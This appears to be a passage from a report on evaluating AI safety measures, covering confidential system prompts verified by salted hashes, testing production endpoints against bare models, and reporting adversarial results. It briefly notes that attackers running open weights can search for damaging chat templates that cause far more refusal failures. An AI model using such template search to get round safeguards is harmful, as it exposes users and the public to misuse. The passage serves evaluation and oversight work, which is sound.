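### Confidential system prompts

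Companies may have good reasons to keep a system prompt private, for example if it describes a safety measure that an attacker could try to avoid. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party, which then writes a statement for the published report. Either method would work for a system prompt.

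A company can also publish a hash of the rendered system prompt without revealing its text. If the hash for the test matches the hash for the product, the two prompts are the same. Before hashing, the company should replace information that changes daily, such as the date, with a fixed placeholder. It should also combine the text with a long random value and keep that value private, so that nobody else can check guesses against the hash.

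Comparing hashes shows whether two prompts differ, but not by how much, so correcting a comma looks the same as deleting every safety rule. Outsiders also have to trust that the published hash belongs to the prompt in use, unless an auditor can see the production system. When the prompt changes, the company could publish the new hash with a short description of the change and the results of a pilot test.

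### Testing the product directly

An evaluator who doesn't know the template can send requests through the production endpoint, which applies the real system prompt, filters and reasoning setting. This gives the best estimate of what ordinary users receive. The evaluator should use the same app or API as those users and check the logs for fallbacks to another model.

A test of the complete product does not show what caused a refusal. A filter may be hiding a weakness in the model that would appear if the filter failed, and the company may change any part of the product the next day. Developers therefore need to test both the model without its safeguards and the complete product. An outside evaluator can repeat a small set of requests at intervals to detect changes, and should save the date and the billed token count each time.

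Attackers who run the weights themselves don't have to use the official template, and Shen and colleagues found far more failures by searching for damaging templates than by testing the default ones. For an open-weight model, a refusal rate measured with the official template is therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to determined misuse. It is still relevant to ordinary use, including harmful requests from people who don't try to alter the prompt.

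Evaluators can report both results if they state what access the adversarial test assumed. They should also report how many variants the tester tried, since a worst case found after ten attempts is not comparable to one found after ten thousand.
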